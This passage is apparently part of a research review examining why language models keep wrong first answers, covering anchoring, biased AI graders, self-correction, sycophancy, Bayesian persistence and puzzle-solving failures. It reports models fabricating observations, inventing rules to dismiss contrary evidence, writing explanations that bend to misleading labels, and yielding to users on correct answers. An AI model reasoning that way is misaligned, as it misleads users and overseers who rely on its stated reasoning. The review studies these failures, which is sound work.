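anchor index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If anchors of 2,500 and 500 led to median estimates of 1,500 and 700, the index would be 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored when the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For stray numbers, they required a significant change averaging more than 20% of the original estimate. The table gives the share of questions that met these standards in five of the eleven models:

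| Model | After a "higher or lower" question | After a stray number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Stray numbers had much less effect on the stronger models, but "higher or lower" questions still influenced about a third of their estimates. Some of that influence may be reasonable, since a person who asks whether the total exceeds 2,500 seems to consider 2,500 plausible. The measure for stray numbers counts a change in either direction, so a model can score as anchored even when its estimate moves away from the number.

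*Anchors in the Machine* did measure the direction of shifts, and found that most were towards the anchor. It scored every percentage from 0 to 100 as a possible answer and took the average, weighted by probability. For example, if a model gave equal chances to 20% and 40%, the average would be 30%. If a high anchor changed the chances to one quarter for 20% and three quarters for 40%, the average would rise to 35%. However, the largest model tested was only Llama 2 7B, and the prompts combined a roulette result with a "larger or smaller" question.

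A further test suggests that anchoring does not depend on the model committing to an answer first. Huang and colleagues disrupted the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and restored them one location at a time to see which affected the estimate. The anchor number and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question mattered, mainly in the earlier layers, while the model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. The test covered only ten questions, but it indicates that the number affected the estimate directly. Anchoring and snowballing both depend on earlier text, but only snowballing requires a claim that the model then supports. The same distinction applies to a sentencing demand heard before a court decision and to the first complaint in a patient's history.

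### Earlier scores shown to AI graders

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and a grader may see a score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the grader saw only the text, the task and the grading criteria. In another, the researchers also told it that the text was a revision and gave it the attempt number and an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

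Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in the second condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, with an average drop of only 0.01. On a creative-writing task, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to GPT-4.1. Its probability of awarding a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero with any of the four earlier scores tested, and it gave a 4 instead. If the number itself had pulled the grade down, an earlier score of 1.0 should have had more effect than one of 3.9. On a summary, however, lower earlier scores did lead to somewhat lower grades.

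In the creative-writing result, the graders seem to have reacted more to being told that the text had failed before than to the score itself. A grader has some reason to take a previous failure seriously, and these graders could not have known that the scores were random.

### Separating the verdict from the explanation

A misleading label might change a grader's verdict, its explanation, or both. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to measure the two effects separately. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them to be ties and the other 92. The labels could therefore change while the summaries in a pair stayed almost equal in quality.

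The graders saw the pairs without labels, with labels presented as true (one summary from a language model, the other from an older automatic method), with those labels flipped, or with placebo labels that looked credible but carried no information. To study the verdict, the researchers counted how often it moved from the unlabelled result towards the summary that the label favoured. To study the explanation, they kept only the pairs on which the grader reached the same verdict with flipped labels as with none, so that a change of verdict could not account for any change in the explanation. They then measured how much the wording changed and whether it became closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label.

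When the verdict did not change, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations leaned towards the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 10% or less of the other three models'. This is the study's most useful result because it shows that a label can affect the justification without changing the decision. The other measure is hard to accept as reported. It is defined as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so the reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower. That would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries close to opposites in meaning.

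The verdicts are difficult to interpret. Without labels, Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs. With the "true" labels it chose that summary every time, and with the labels flipped it still chose it 800 times. The paper describes this as negligible anchoring in the main text and as strong anchoring in the appendix. Either way, the graders were not simply preferring whichever summary carried the favoured label.

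The researchers also compared three grading protocols. In the baseline, they asked the grader for a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, a structured chain of thought, they asked it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, which often made the effect of labels larger. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the grader wrote notes with quoted evidence, which were then locked, and it could score and rank the summaries only from those notes. This greatly reduced how much the labels changed the verdicts. Gemma declared a tie in 925 of 1,000 pairs with "true" labels, compared with 937 without labels.

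Those ties were mostly right for this set of near-identical summaries, and the baseline graders never declared a tie. But a label can show little effect under a protocol that nearly always produces a tie, so the result may not hold for pairs in which one summary is clearly better.

Another condition is a problem for the text-following view. After the graders had given a verdict under flipped labels, the researchers revealed the true ones. Under the baseline protocol, the graders changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, even though their original verdict was already in the text. The simple version of the view does not explain which part of the text models follow when two parts disagree.

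### Hiding the earlier answer

If visible text causes the error, hiding it should often make the error disappear. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked it again with its first choice either visible or replaced by "xx". It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When a supposed second model recommended the other option, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. With no recommendation, it never changed a visible answer.

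The same words in the text therefore strongly affected whether the model changed its answer. These figures include every change, even those from right to wrong, so they do not measure how many errors the model corrected.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was merely copying. On a task it could do perfectly, deciding which of two numbers was even, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The model evidently relies less on a written answer when it can easily work out that the answer is wrong, but it still kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time.

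Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reclassify 222 marketing messages that an earlier model had misclassified under a company's compliance rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of them when it could not see the old label and 11.26% when it could. Hiding the old label almost doubled the correction rate, as this view predicts. But GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label 65.77% of the time even when the old label was hidden, so most of the errors had some other source, such as the difficulty of the message or a weakness that the two models shared.

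### The same mistake from a user and from the model

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error in view and changed only its apparent author. In one condition a user's message contained the mistake, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words appeared as the beginning of the model's own response, and the model could continue from there. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as:

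blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28 / 0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could correct an error when it came from the user, but they usually left it uncorrected in their own response.

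This counts against the simplest form of the text-following view, because the wrong statement was in the text whether the user or the model had written it. A better version would account for what usually comes next, which is a reply after a user's false statement and the end of the response after the model's own finished answer. Tsui found that ordinary training examples of good responses rarely contain words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Models without reasoning training have therefore been trained on few responses in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it.

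When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average without any new training. This supports the explanation, because the word adds no fact about the problem but makes a correction a natural way to continue. Reasoning models, which often produce such words themselves, had little or no blind spot, and some did better on their own errors than on the user's. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of authorship from that of position, because the model's error always came in the middle of its turn and the user's always came before that turn. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adds that earlier work had not formally explained why models have more trouble detecting errors in statements they produced.

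The mistakes in the main test were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The higher figures that Zhang and colleagues reported, 67% and 87%, came from a different kind of check. Asking whether 3 divides 10,733 tests one claim without the argument around it. Moving an error into a user's message changes its author but leaves the wrong text in view, so the low figure could reflect missing knowledge, the continuing influence of that text, or both.

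## The view that keeping the first answer is often sound

The sceptical view holds that keeping the first answer is often the right policy, whereas the two previous views treat it as a fault that needs explaining. If a model's first answers are usually correct, a later step that contradicts one of them may well be wrong. A model that keeps a wrong answer may have weighed the evidence sensibly and still been wrong, or may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the error. Most failures would then be ordinary mistakes, not the result of a special tendency to defend the first answer.

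### When to keep an answer

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a reasoner should have after meeting new evidence:

P(right | evidence) = P(evidence | right) × P(right) / [P(evidence | right) × P(right) + P(evidence | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to an algebra problem, and answers it holds with that confidence are in fact right 90% of the time. It checks its work and gets a different result. Assume that its checks wrongly contradict 10% of right answers and correctly contradict 60% of wrong ones. Its confidence should fall to:

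(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.15 = 60%

The model should be much less sure, but the first answer is still the better bet.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that enalapril triggered the cough in Farag's case, and then notices that the cough began before the prescription. If the drug were the trigger, the vignette would show that order only if it had a date wrong, say 1% of the time. If something else were the trigger, the cough might easily have come first, say half the time. The model's confidence should fall to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.05), or about 15%, and it should drop the answer. A model with high initial confidence can reasonably ignore an unreliable check, but not evidence that would be nearly impossible if its answer were right.

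The argument also requires the initial confidence to be accurate. If the algebra model's "90%" answers were right only half the time, the same failed check should lower its confidence to about 14%.

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with this rule in their latitude experiment, where the supposed second model's opposing advice came with a stated accuracy. With only two options, the rule is to switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your own confidence. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should never make you switch. When Gemma could not see its first choice, it usually switched on the advice of a 50% adviser unless its own confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have.

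Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect, raising Gemma's confidence about 21 percentage points above the ideal when it received no advice. When Gemma saw both its answer and opposing advice, it was about 9 points too confident. Its persistence in that case was therefore not far from sound on average, but only because two opposite errors largely cancelled out.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

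In a hypothetical run, the algebra model attempts 1,000 problems and gets 900 right at first. Its checks contradict 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. If it keeps its first answer in all 150 cases, it will be right in 90 of them. A researcher who collects only wrong final answers will find the 60 cases in which the model ignored a valid check and none of the 90 in which it ignored a faulty one. Those 60 failures may contain invented justifications worth studying, but the researcher can't tell from them whether keeping the first answer causes more errors than it prevents.

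For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark every point at which the reasoning reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the time, further reasoning led back to the same answer or, if the answer was right, to an equivalent one. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases. Reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

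These figures make the models look worse than they are, because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on average when it was stopped at its first answer and 84.7% when it reasoned to the end. The 90% figure counts repeated right answers along with repeated wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often a model kept an error it had good reason to correct.

The same problem affects tests of whether reasoning changes an answer at all. Lanham and colleagues treated an answer that stays the same with and without a chain of thought as a sign of post hoc reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated this measurement on three other families of models. Some weak models tended to choose a particular letter, so the researchers divided each model's rate of unchanged answers by how often it chose the same letter after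 they shuffled the options. The adjusted rate tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit), which suggests that an answer often stays the same because the model can answer correctly without the chain of thought.

However, the adjustment probably creates part of that correlation. An accurate model chooses the right option under its new letter, so it seldom repeats the old letter, and dividing by that low repetition rate gives a high score. Without the adjustment, R² was only 0.025.

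### Giving up a right answer

A model can also fail by giving up an answer too easily. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested this in 17 models with questions from two medical exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and with clinical cases published in *JAMA* journals. In their "stick-or-switch" test, a model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. If it chose correctly, the researchers suggested another wrong option without arguing for it, and asked the model to stick or switch. They repeated this until the model switched or no options were left.

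The table compares the percentage of right answers when models saw all the options at once with the percentage that survived every suggestion:

| Model | MedQA, all at once | MedQA, one by one | JAMA cases, all at once | JAMA cases, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
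| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 60.7 | 12.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 38.9 |

The averages exaggerate the typical loss because three models did much worse than the rest. A coin toss at every turn would preserve an answer 12.5% of the time over three turns and 6.25% over four. The 8, 14 and 32 billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 all scored close to one of these values on every set, which looks more like random choice than deference to the user. Without them, the average drop on MedQA is about 7.6 percentage points instead of 16.4. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B still lost many correct diagnoses on the harder JAMA cases. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether doing so would have helped them keep correct answers.

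In another version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the correct choice was "none of the above". Models that chose it then received one more suggestion, either the right answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of right suggestions and 53.0% of wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of right ones and 20.1% of wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call it "blind switching" when a model accepts both at nearly the same rate. Several models did this, but GPT-5.2 did not. On MedQA it accepted 93.1% of right suggestions and only 4.2% of wrong ones, which shows that a model can be open to correction without accepting whatever the user proposes.

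### When the reasoning bends to the user

A model under pressure from a user may change its reasoning as well as its answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) gave five reasoning models questions about images: clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. They repeated the questions that each model had answered correctly, this time with a user favouring a wrong answer. The user simply stated it, presented it as a belief, expressed confidence in it, claimed authority or said that others agreed. The researchers used three language models to assess whether the reasoning adopted the user's claim without a check against the image.

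The simple statement was the most effective, leading models to the user's wrong answer 57.9% of the time on average when it came with the question. Reasoning and answer nearly always changed together. With the clock faces, the first error in the reasoning was usually in the model's description of the image, which now put the hands in different positions. The worst result came from the pathology questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning changed to agree with the user 95.7% of the time when the user objected after it had answered.

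Those pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, and the models first got only 79 to 99 of the 150 right, when guessing would get about 75. Many of the correct answers they gave up must have been lucky guesses. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner who is barely more accurate than chance can rationally defer to someone who seems to know. The models also gave way much less often on the questions that all five had answered correctly. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.9% to 6.0% on these questions, although they also included a larger share of the stereotype questions, on which models gave way least often.

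To test whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers, the researchers took cases in which a model had yielded to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written earlier, left the user's claim in place and asked for an answer. This restored 79.2% of the right answers on the mathematics problems but only 31.4% on pathology. So written reasoning strongly influences answers that need several steps of working. Cox and colleagues similarly found that misleading reasoning could override an early answer. On the pathology questions, models usually followed the user's claim even when given correct reasoning.

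### Whether training for more revision would make this worse

Training a model to change its mind more readily could make it easier to talk out of a right answer. The most direct evidence comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. Sycophancy here means giving a user's opinion more weight than it deserves. The researchers added a claim that contradicted a model's answer, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. The claim was false for half of the questions and true for the other half, which the model had first answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so much of its apparent resistance to sycophancy was a general reluctance to revise.

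The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller models. In each, they found 1,000 weights (numbers learned in training) that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. This shows that reducing deference can reduce useful revision. It is plausible that training for revision would also increase deference, but the study did not test this.

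*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that models trained only to resist persuasion largely lost their ability to accept right answers, while those trained only to accept it generally got worse at resisting wrong ones. Training on both kinds of example gave the best overall accuracy. One-sided training therefore risks a trade-off, but a model can learn to do both.

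Training a model on more examples of revision may not make it correct itself more often. Kang and colleagues trained two models on different sets of correct solutions. The share of solutions that contained a corrected mistake ranged from none to all across the sets. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next one would be right stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend as that share increased.

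Asking a model to reconsider also has mixed results. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges containing no new information made models abandon correct answers but did not repair wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), such challenges did help models correct themselves when they could reason before replying. Pressure can also help by accident. *BASIL* (2025) found that when models had changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence, sycophancy nearly always moved them closer to the Bayesian answer. A model that changes its mind more often may therefore be no better at weighing evidence.

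### The Martingale Score

Telling sound persistence from entrenchment requires a measure of how confidence changes, whether or not the answer does. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, based one on a property of Bayesian reasoning. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and a rational reasoner's confidence should behave this way:

E[final confidence | starting confidence = p] = p

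If you could predict that further thought would make you more confident, you should already be more confident now.

The algebra example satisfies this condition. Before its check, the model is 90% confident. There is a 15% chance that the check will contradict its answer and lower its confidence to 60%, and an 85% chance that the check will agree and raise it to about 95.3%. Its expected confidence after the check is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 95.3%, or 90%, the same as before. The model keeps its answer in both cases, but its confidence responds to the result and doesn't drift in a predictable direction. An entrenched model would tend to become more confident in whatever it believed at the start, for instance by explaining away failed checks.

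To detect such a drift across many questions, the researchers fitted a straight line:

change in confidence = β₀ + β₁ × starting confidence + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. Confidence here means the probability of "yes", so a low value is a belief in "no". Suppose that questions starting at 0.8 end on average at 0.9, and questions starting at 0.3 end at 0.2. The changes are +0.1 and −0.1, and the slope is:

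β₁ = (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4

Both groups have moved further in the direction they first leaned. A slope of zero would mean there was no such pattern, and a negative slope would mean beliefs tended to move back towards the middle.

Final beliefs can be more accurate than initial ones even when the slope is positive. If events that started at 0.8 happened 90% of the time, and those that started at 0.3 happened 20% of the time, the initial beliefs were too close to 50% and the drift corrected them. A positive slope means that the starting and final confidence can't both be right, but real outcomes are needed to tell which is wrong. The slope is also measured across a set of responses, so it can't identify a single response as a rationalisation.

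He and colleagues applied the score to forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. They ran each model under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

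With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These values are much smaller than the 0.4 in the example, but each is for a single step of reasoning. At 0.037 per step, two beliefs that began 0.5 apart would be about 0.72 apart after ten steps. The instruction to think critically barely changed the overall average (0.072 with it, 0.075 without). DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, but one model is too few to establish that the training was the reason.

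The researchers checked the forecasts against what happened using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Combinations of model and instruction with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. For forecasts, this is evidence against the charitable reading that the models were correcting underconfident first beliefs. The study did not show the same link for paper decisions, and opinions have no outcome to check.

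The main weakness is how the researchers measured confidence. They gave GPT-4o the written reasoning and asked it to estimate after each step, as an independent observer, the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-4o also made the starting estimate, before seeing any reasoning. The score may therefore partly measure how far a one-sided argument persuades GPT-4o, which could differ from the confidence of the model that wrote it. Two people who rated small samples agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but this shows only that they and GPT-4o read the text similarly.

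GPT-4o also received all the steps at once. It was told to use only the steps up to each point, but knowing the conclusion could have pulled its early estimates towards it. That alone would produce a positive slope, even for a model whose confidence did not drift predictably.

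## What models do when their reasoning finds the error

The three views differ most clearly over what a model should do when it meets evidence that rules out its first answer, or works out the right answer itself. In their simplest forms, they predict the following:

| View | After decisive contrary evidence | After working out the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is settled before the reasoning | Keeps the first answer and invents support if necessary | Returns to the first answer |
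| The model follows what is already in the text | Keeps the first answer if much of the text supports it | Usually continues from the right answer, which is now the latest text |
| Keeping the first answer is often sound | Changes its answer unless it misreads the evidence | Adopts the right answer unless it has reason to distrust its working |

The last column offers the better test, because a model that has just stated the right answer as its conclusion can't have overlooked it.

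### Wrong beliefs in visual puzzles

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 125 interactive puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs. A model sees a screenshot, clicks or drags, sees the result in a new screenshot, and finally submits its answer by clicking "Verify". Some puzzles involve a fixed scene, such as identifying which toys stand behind a cylinder, and others need a series of moves. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, solved 74.1%.

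To see how wrong answers persist, the researchers collected all 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B at one version of each puzzle. These models are open-weight (their developers publish the trained parameters), so the researchers could read all of their long reasoning. In a sample they read by hand, each failure came from one wrong belief, either a misreading of the screen or a false assumption about the task. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled where the belief first appeared in each attempt and what became of it.

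The belief appeared within the first two steps in 68% of attempts, when the median attempt had written only 18% of its reasoning. Each row of this table is a subset of the one above it:

| What the reasoning did | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formed the wrong belief | 293 | 100% |
| Questioned it at least once | 262 | 89.4% |
| Worked out the correct solution | 58 | 19.8% |
| Gave up the wrong belief | 22 | 7.5% |
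| Ended with the correct view | 19 | 6.5% |

A model had to do very little to question a belief. For example, in a puzzle about restoring a cut-up photograph, Qwen3.8-Max noticed that the seams on a bench ran the wrong way, but called the orientation ambiguous and left the piece as it was. To work out the correct solution, a model also had to state all or most of the answer as its own conclusion and support it with an observation or a calculation.

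In 36 of the 58 attempts that got this far, the model returned to its first belief. In one puzzle, the model had to predict where a falling block would land. It calculated the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

A transcript from Kimi K3 shows such a reversal. The model had to follow a crate across stacked blocks and tap the square where it landed. It misjudged a purple block as two squares long instead of three, so it chose a teal square. It later calculated that the crate would land on a blue square and wrote "CONCLUSION FLIPS". But it had also placed the blue square one level too low, so it decided that the heights didn't match and went back to teal.

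This case has all four parts of the test for defending a first answer, including a false claim that favours it, but the mistake about height may have been an ordinary misreading. If so, the model had two conflicting readings of the same picture and relied on the wrong one, which is the kind of failure the third view predicts.

Another case is harder to explain as a misreading. Qwen3.8-Max had to tap the three toys behind a red cylinder, and at first it took a purple ball to be one of them. It then noticed that the ball seemed to rest on top of the cylinder, which would leave exactly three toys behind the cylinder. But it wrote "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen" and tapped the ball anyway. Nothing on the page ruled out stacking. The model confabulated a rule to dismiss evidence it had already noticed.

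### How often the models invented support

Ding and colleagues counted three behaviours that kept wrong beliefs in place:

| Behaviour | All 293 failures | 36 that rejected the correct solution | 31 that never questioned the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated an observation | 74% | 86% | 55% |
| Relied on an invented rule about such puzzles | 66% | 89% | 16% |
| Submitted an unsure answer to see what would happen | 55% | 81% | 32% |

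"Fabricated an observation" means that the model reported seeing something that supported its belief but was not on the screen. Most commonly, the model looked again and repeated its first misreading. In a maze puzzle, for example, Qwen3.8-Max twice reported an open passage where there was an unbroken wall. A model that misjudges a wall once may well misjudge it again, even if it has no tendency to defend its answer. Misreading is common even in the best models. In a separate analysis of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, perception errors were the decisive error in 57.1% of failures.

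The amount of reasoning also affects these figures, because an attempt counts if the behaviour occurs once. When each model's attempts are split into quarters by reasoning length, the share with a fabricated observation rises from 58% in the shortest quarter to 85% in the longest. If fabrication occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length of the shortest attempts would raise their share to 82% (1 − 0.42²). Harder puzzles may also lead to longer reasoning and more mistakes. The increase is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that models use long reasoning to defend wrong beliefs.

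Attempts that worked out a second solution were probably longer than those that never questioned the first, which could explain some of the difference in the table. By the same calculation, at a constant rate, about two and a half times as much reasoning would raise fabricated observations from 55% to 86%, while raising invented rules from 16% to 89% would take about thirteen times as much. The difference in invented rules is therefore more convincing. An invented rule is a claim about how such puzzles usually work, so it is also less likely than a fabricated observation to come from misreading a picture. The difference between 86% and the overall figure of 74% is small enough to be chance in a group of 36.

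A model that submits its first answer blind may be guessing, and may no longer favour that answer. In a puzzle about folded paper, for example, Kimi K3 decided that it could not work out the geometry and wrote that the page would probably reset if its answer was wrong, although each attempt got only one check. Models submitted their first answer blind in 81% of the attempts in which they rejected a correct solution.

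### What these failures can establish

The largest limitation, as with any collection of failures, is that a model that corrected its belief in time would normally solve the puzzle and drop out of the sample. Nearly all of the 19 corrections came only after the screen showed that the puzzle was lost. In one, Kimi K3 let a robot vacuum take another turn, saw a message that the robot had swallowed a toy, and only then worked out which way it had been about to move.

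The 7.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often these models give up wrong beliefs. They made 375 attempts at this set of puzzles and solved 82. If none of those 82 involved a correction, the models ended with the correct view in 19 of the 58 attempts (33%) in which they started with a wrong belief and worked out the solution. If all 82 did, the rate would be 101 of 140 (72%). The rate could be anywhere between the two, so the data show that models sometimes reject a correct solution they have found, but not that they usually do.

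The labels are also uncertain. One author checked 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels, which is good overall, but several labels in a group of 36 could still be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 also had the correct solution when it labelled the attempts, which may have made it more likely to label a passing idea as a conclusion.

The findings may not hold for other models either. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's hardly changed. The two models that improved were therefore not using the extra reasoning only to justify mistakes.

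The 36 reversals fit the first view, although no one examined the models' activations to see whether their answers were already settled. The reversals count against the simplest version of the text-following view, in which a model follows its most recent conclusion, because that conclusion was the right answer. But most of the reasoning in a typical attempt built on the wrong belief, so a model that follows the bulk of its text could make the same reversal.

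### When the evidence is a written rule

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses text-only problems, which remove the difficulty of reading a picture, to test what models do with general rules that allow exceptions. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy. A reasoner should conclude that block A is on the table, but withdraw that conclusion on learning that block A is an exception. The benchmark uses longer chains of such rules, with made-up names so that models can't rely on facts about the objects learned in training.

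After each new fact, the model said whether the conclusion held (yes, no or unknown). It then said whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. A program worked out the correct answers from the rules. The researchers looked at cases in which the model's previous answer was yes and compared its accuracy after two kinds of evidence:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence

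GPT-5-mini scored 87.1% after supporting evidence and 20.3% after defeating evidence, a gap of 66.8 percentage points. Yet it correctly said that the defeating evidence weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time. The table shows the same measures for several models, all as percentages:

| Model | Right answer after supporting evidence | Right answer after defeating evidence | Recognised defeating evidence as weakening |
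|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 97.6 | 30.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 88.1 | 87.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 97.0 |

Sadhu and colleagues describe the mismatch as a model knowing something but not using it in its answer. The order of the questions makes this doubtful, because the models judged the effect of the evidence only after answering. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, recognition fell from 97.0% to 26.4% for Gemma 4 31B and from 80.3% to 41.4% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, so they qualify their claim. The bias gap persisted under the reversed order, staying about the same for Gemma 4 31B and growing for the other five models.

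GPT-5-mini was not among those six. The researchers also counted how often a model ended with its initial answer when the correct answer had changed during the conversation. GPT-5-mini did so only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. This is puzzling because a model that kept answering yes after most defeating evidence should have a higher figure, unless it usually changed its answer a few facts later.

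One possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini often moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the benchmark required "no". That answer would be wrong, but it would still respond to the evidence and be consistent with saying that the evidence weakened the conclusion. The accuracy score counts both this and a refusal to change as wrong. Even a model that kept answering "yes" would not necessarily contradict itself, because in ordinary language evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

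GPT-5-mini also scored almost the same after supporting evidence (100%) and defeating evidence (99.7%) on a second type of problem, in which members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them. If it were generally reluctant to revise, it should have scored lower after defeating evidence here too, so its difficulty probably lies in how it interprets the first type of rule.

The evidence that models fail to revise is stronger for GPT-5.1 and for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, because both often kept their initial answer to the end. Reasoning reduced Qwen's gap on the first type of problem from 67.0 percentage points to 0.8, which would be surprising if reasoning mainly defended a settled answer. None of these results shows confabulation, because the researchers scored short answers and did not check the models' explanations for false claims.

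### Failing to update and failing to consider alternatives

A model can also keep a wrong answer because it never seriously considers another one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures in a study of faults in cloud computing systems. A fault in one component often sets off alarms in others, so an alarm may not come from the component that failed. Six open-weight models received the alarms from a single fault and had to propose three possible causes. In some versions of the task, they could also use tools to inspect the system's components and connections.

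The researchers developed a list of 16 reasoning failures by reading the models' work, and GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 attempts. The list includes these three:

- **Failure to update belief:** the model doesn't revise a claim that later evidence or a tool's output contradicts.
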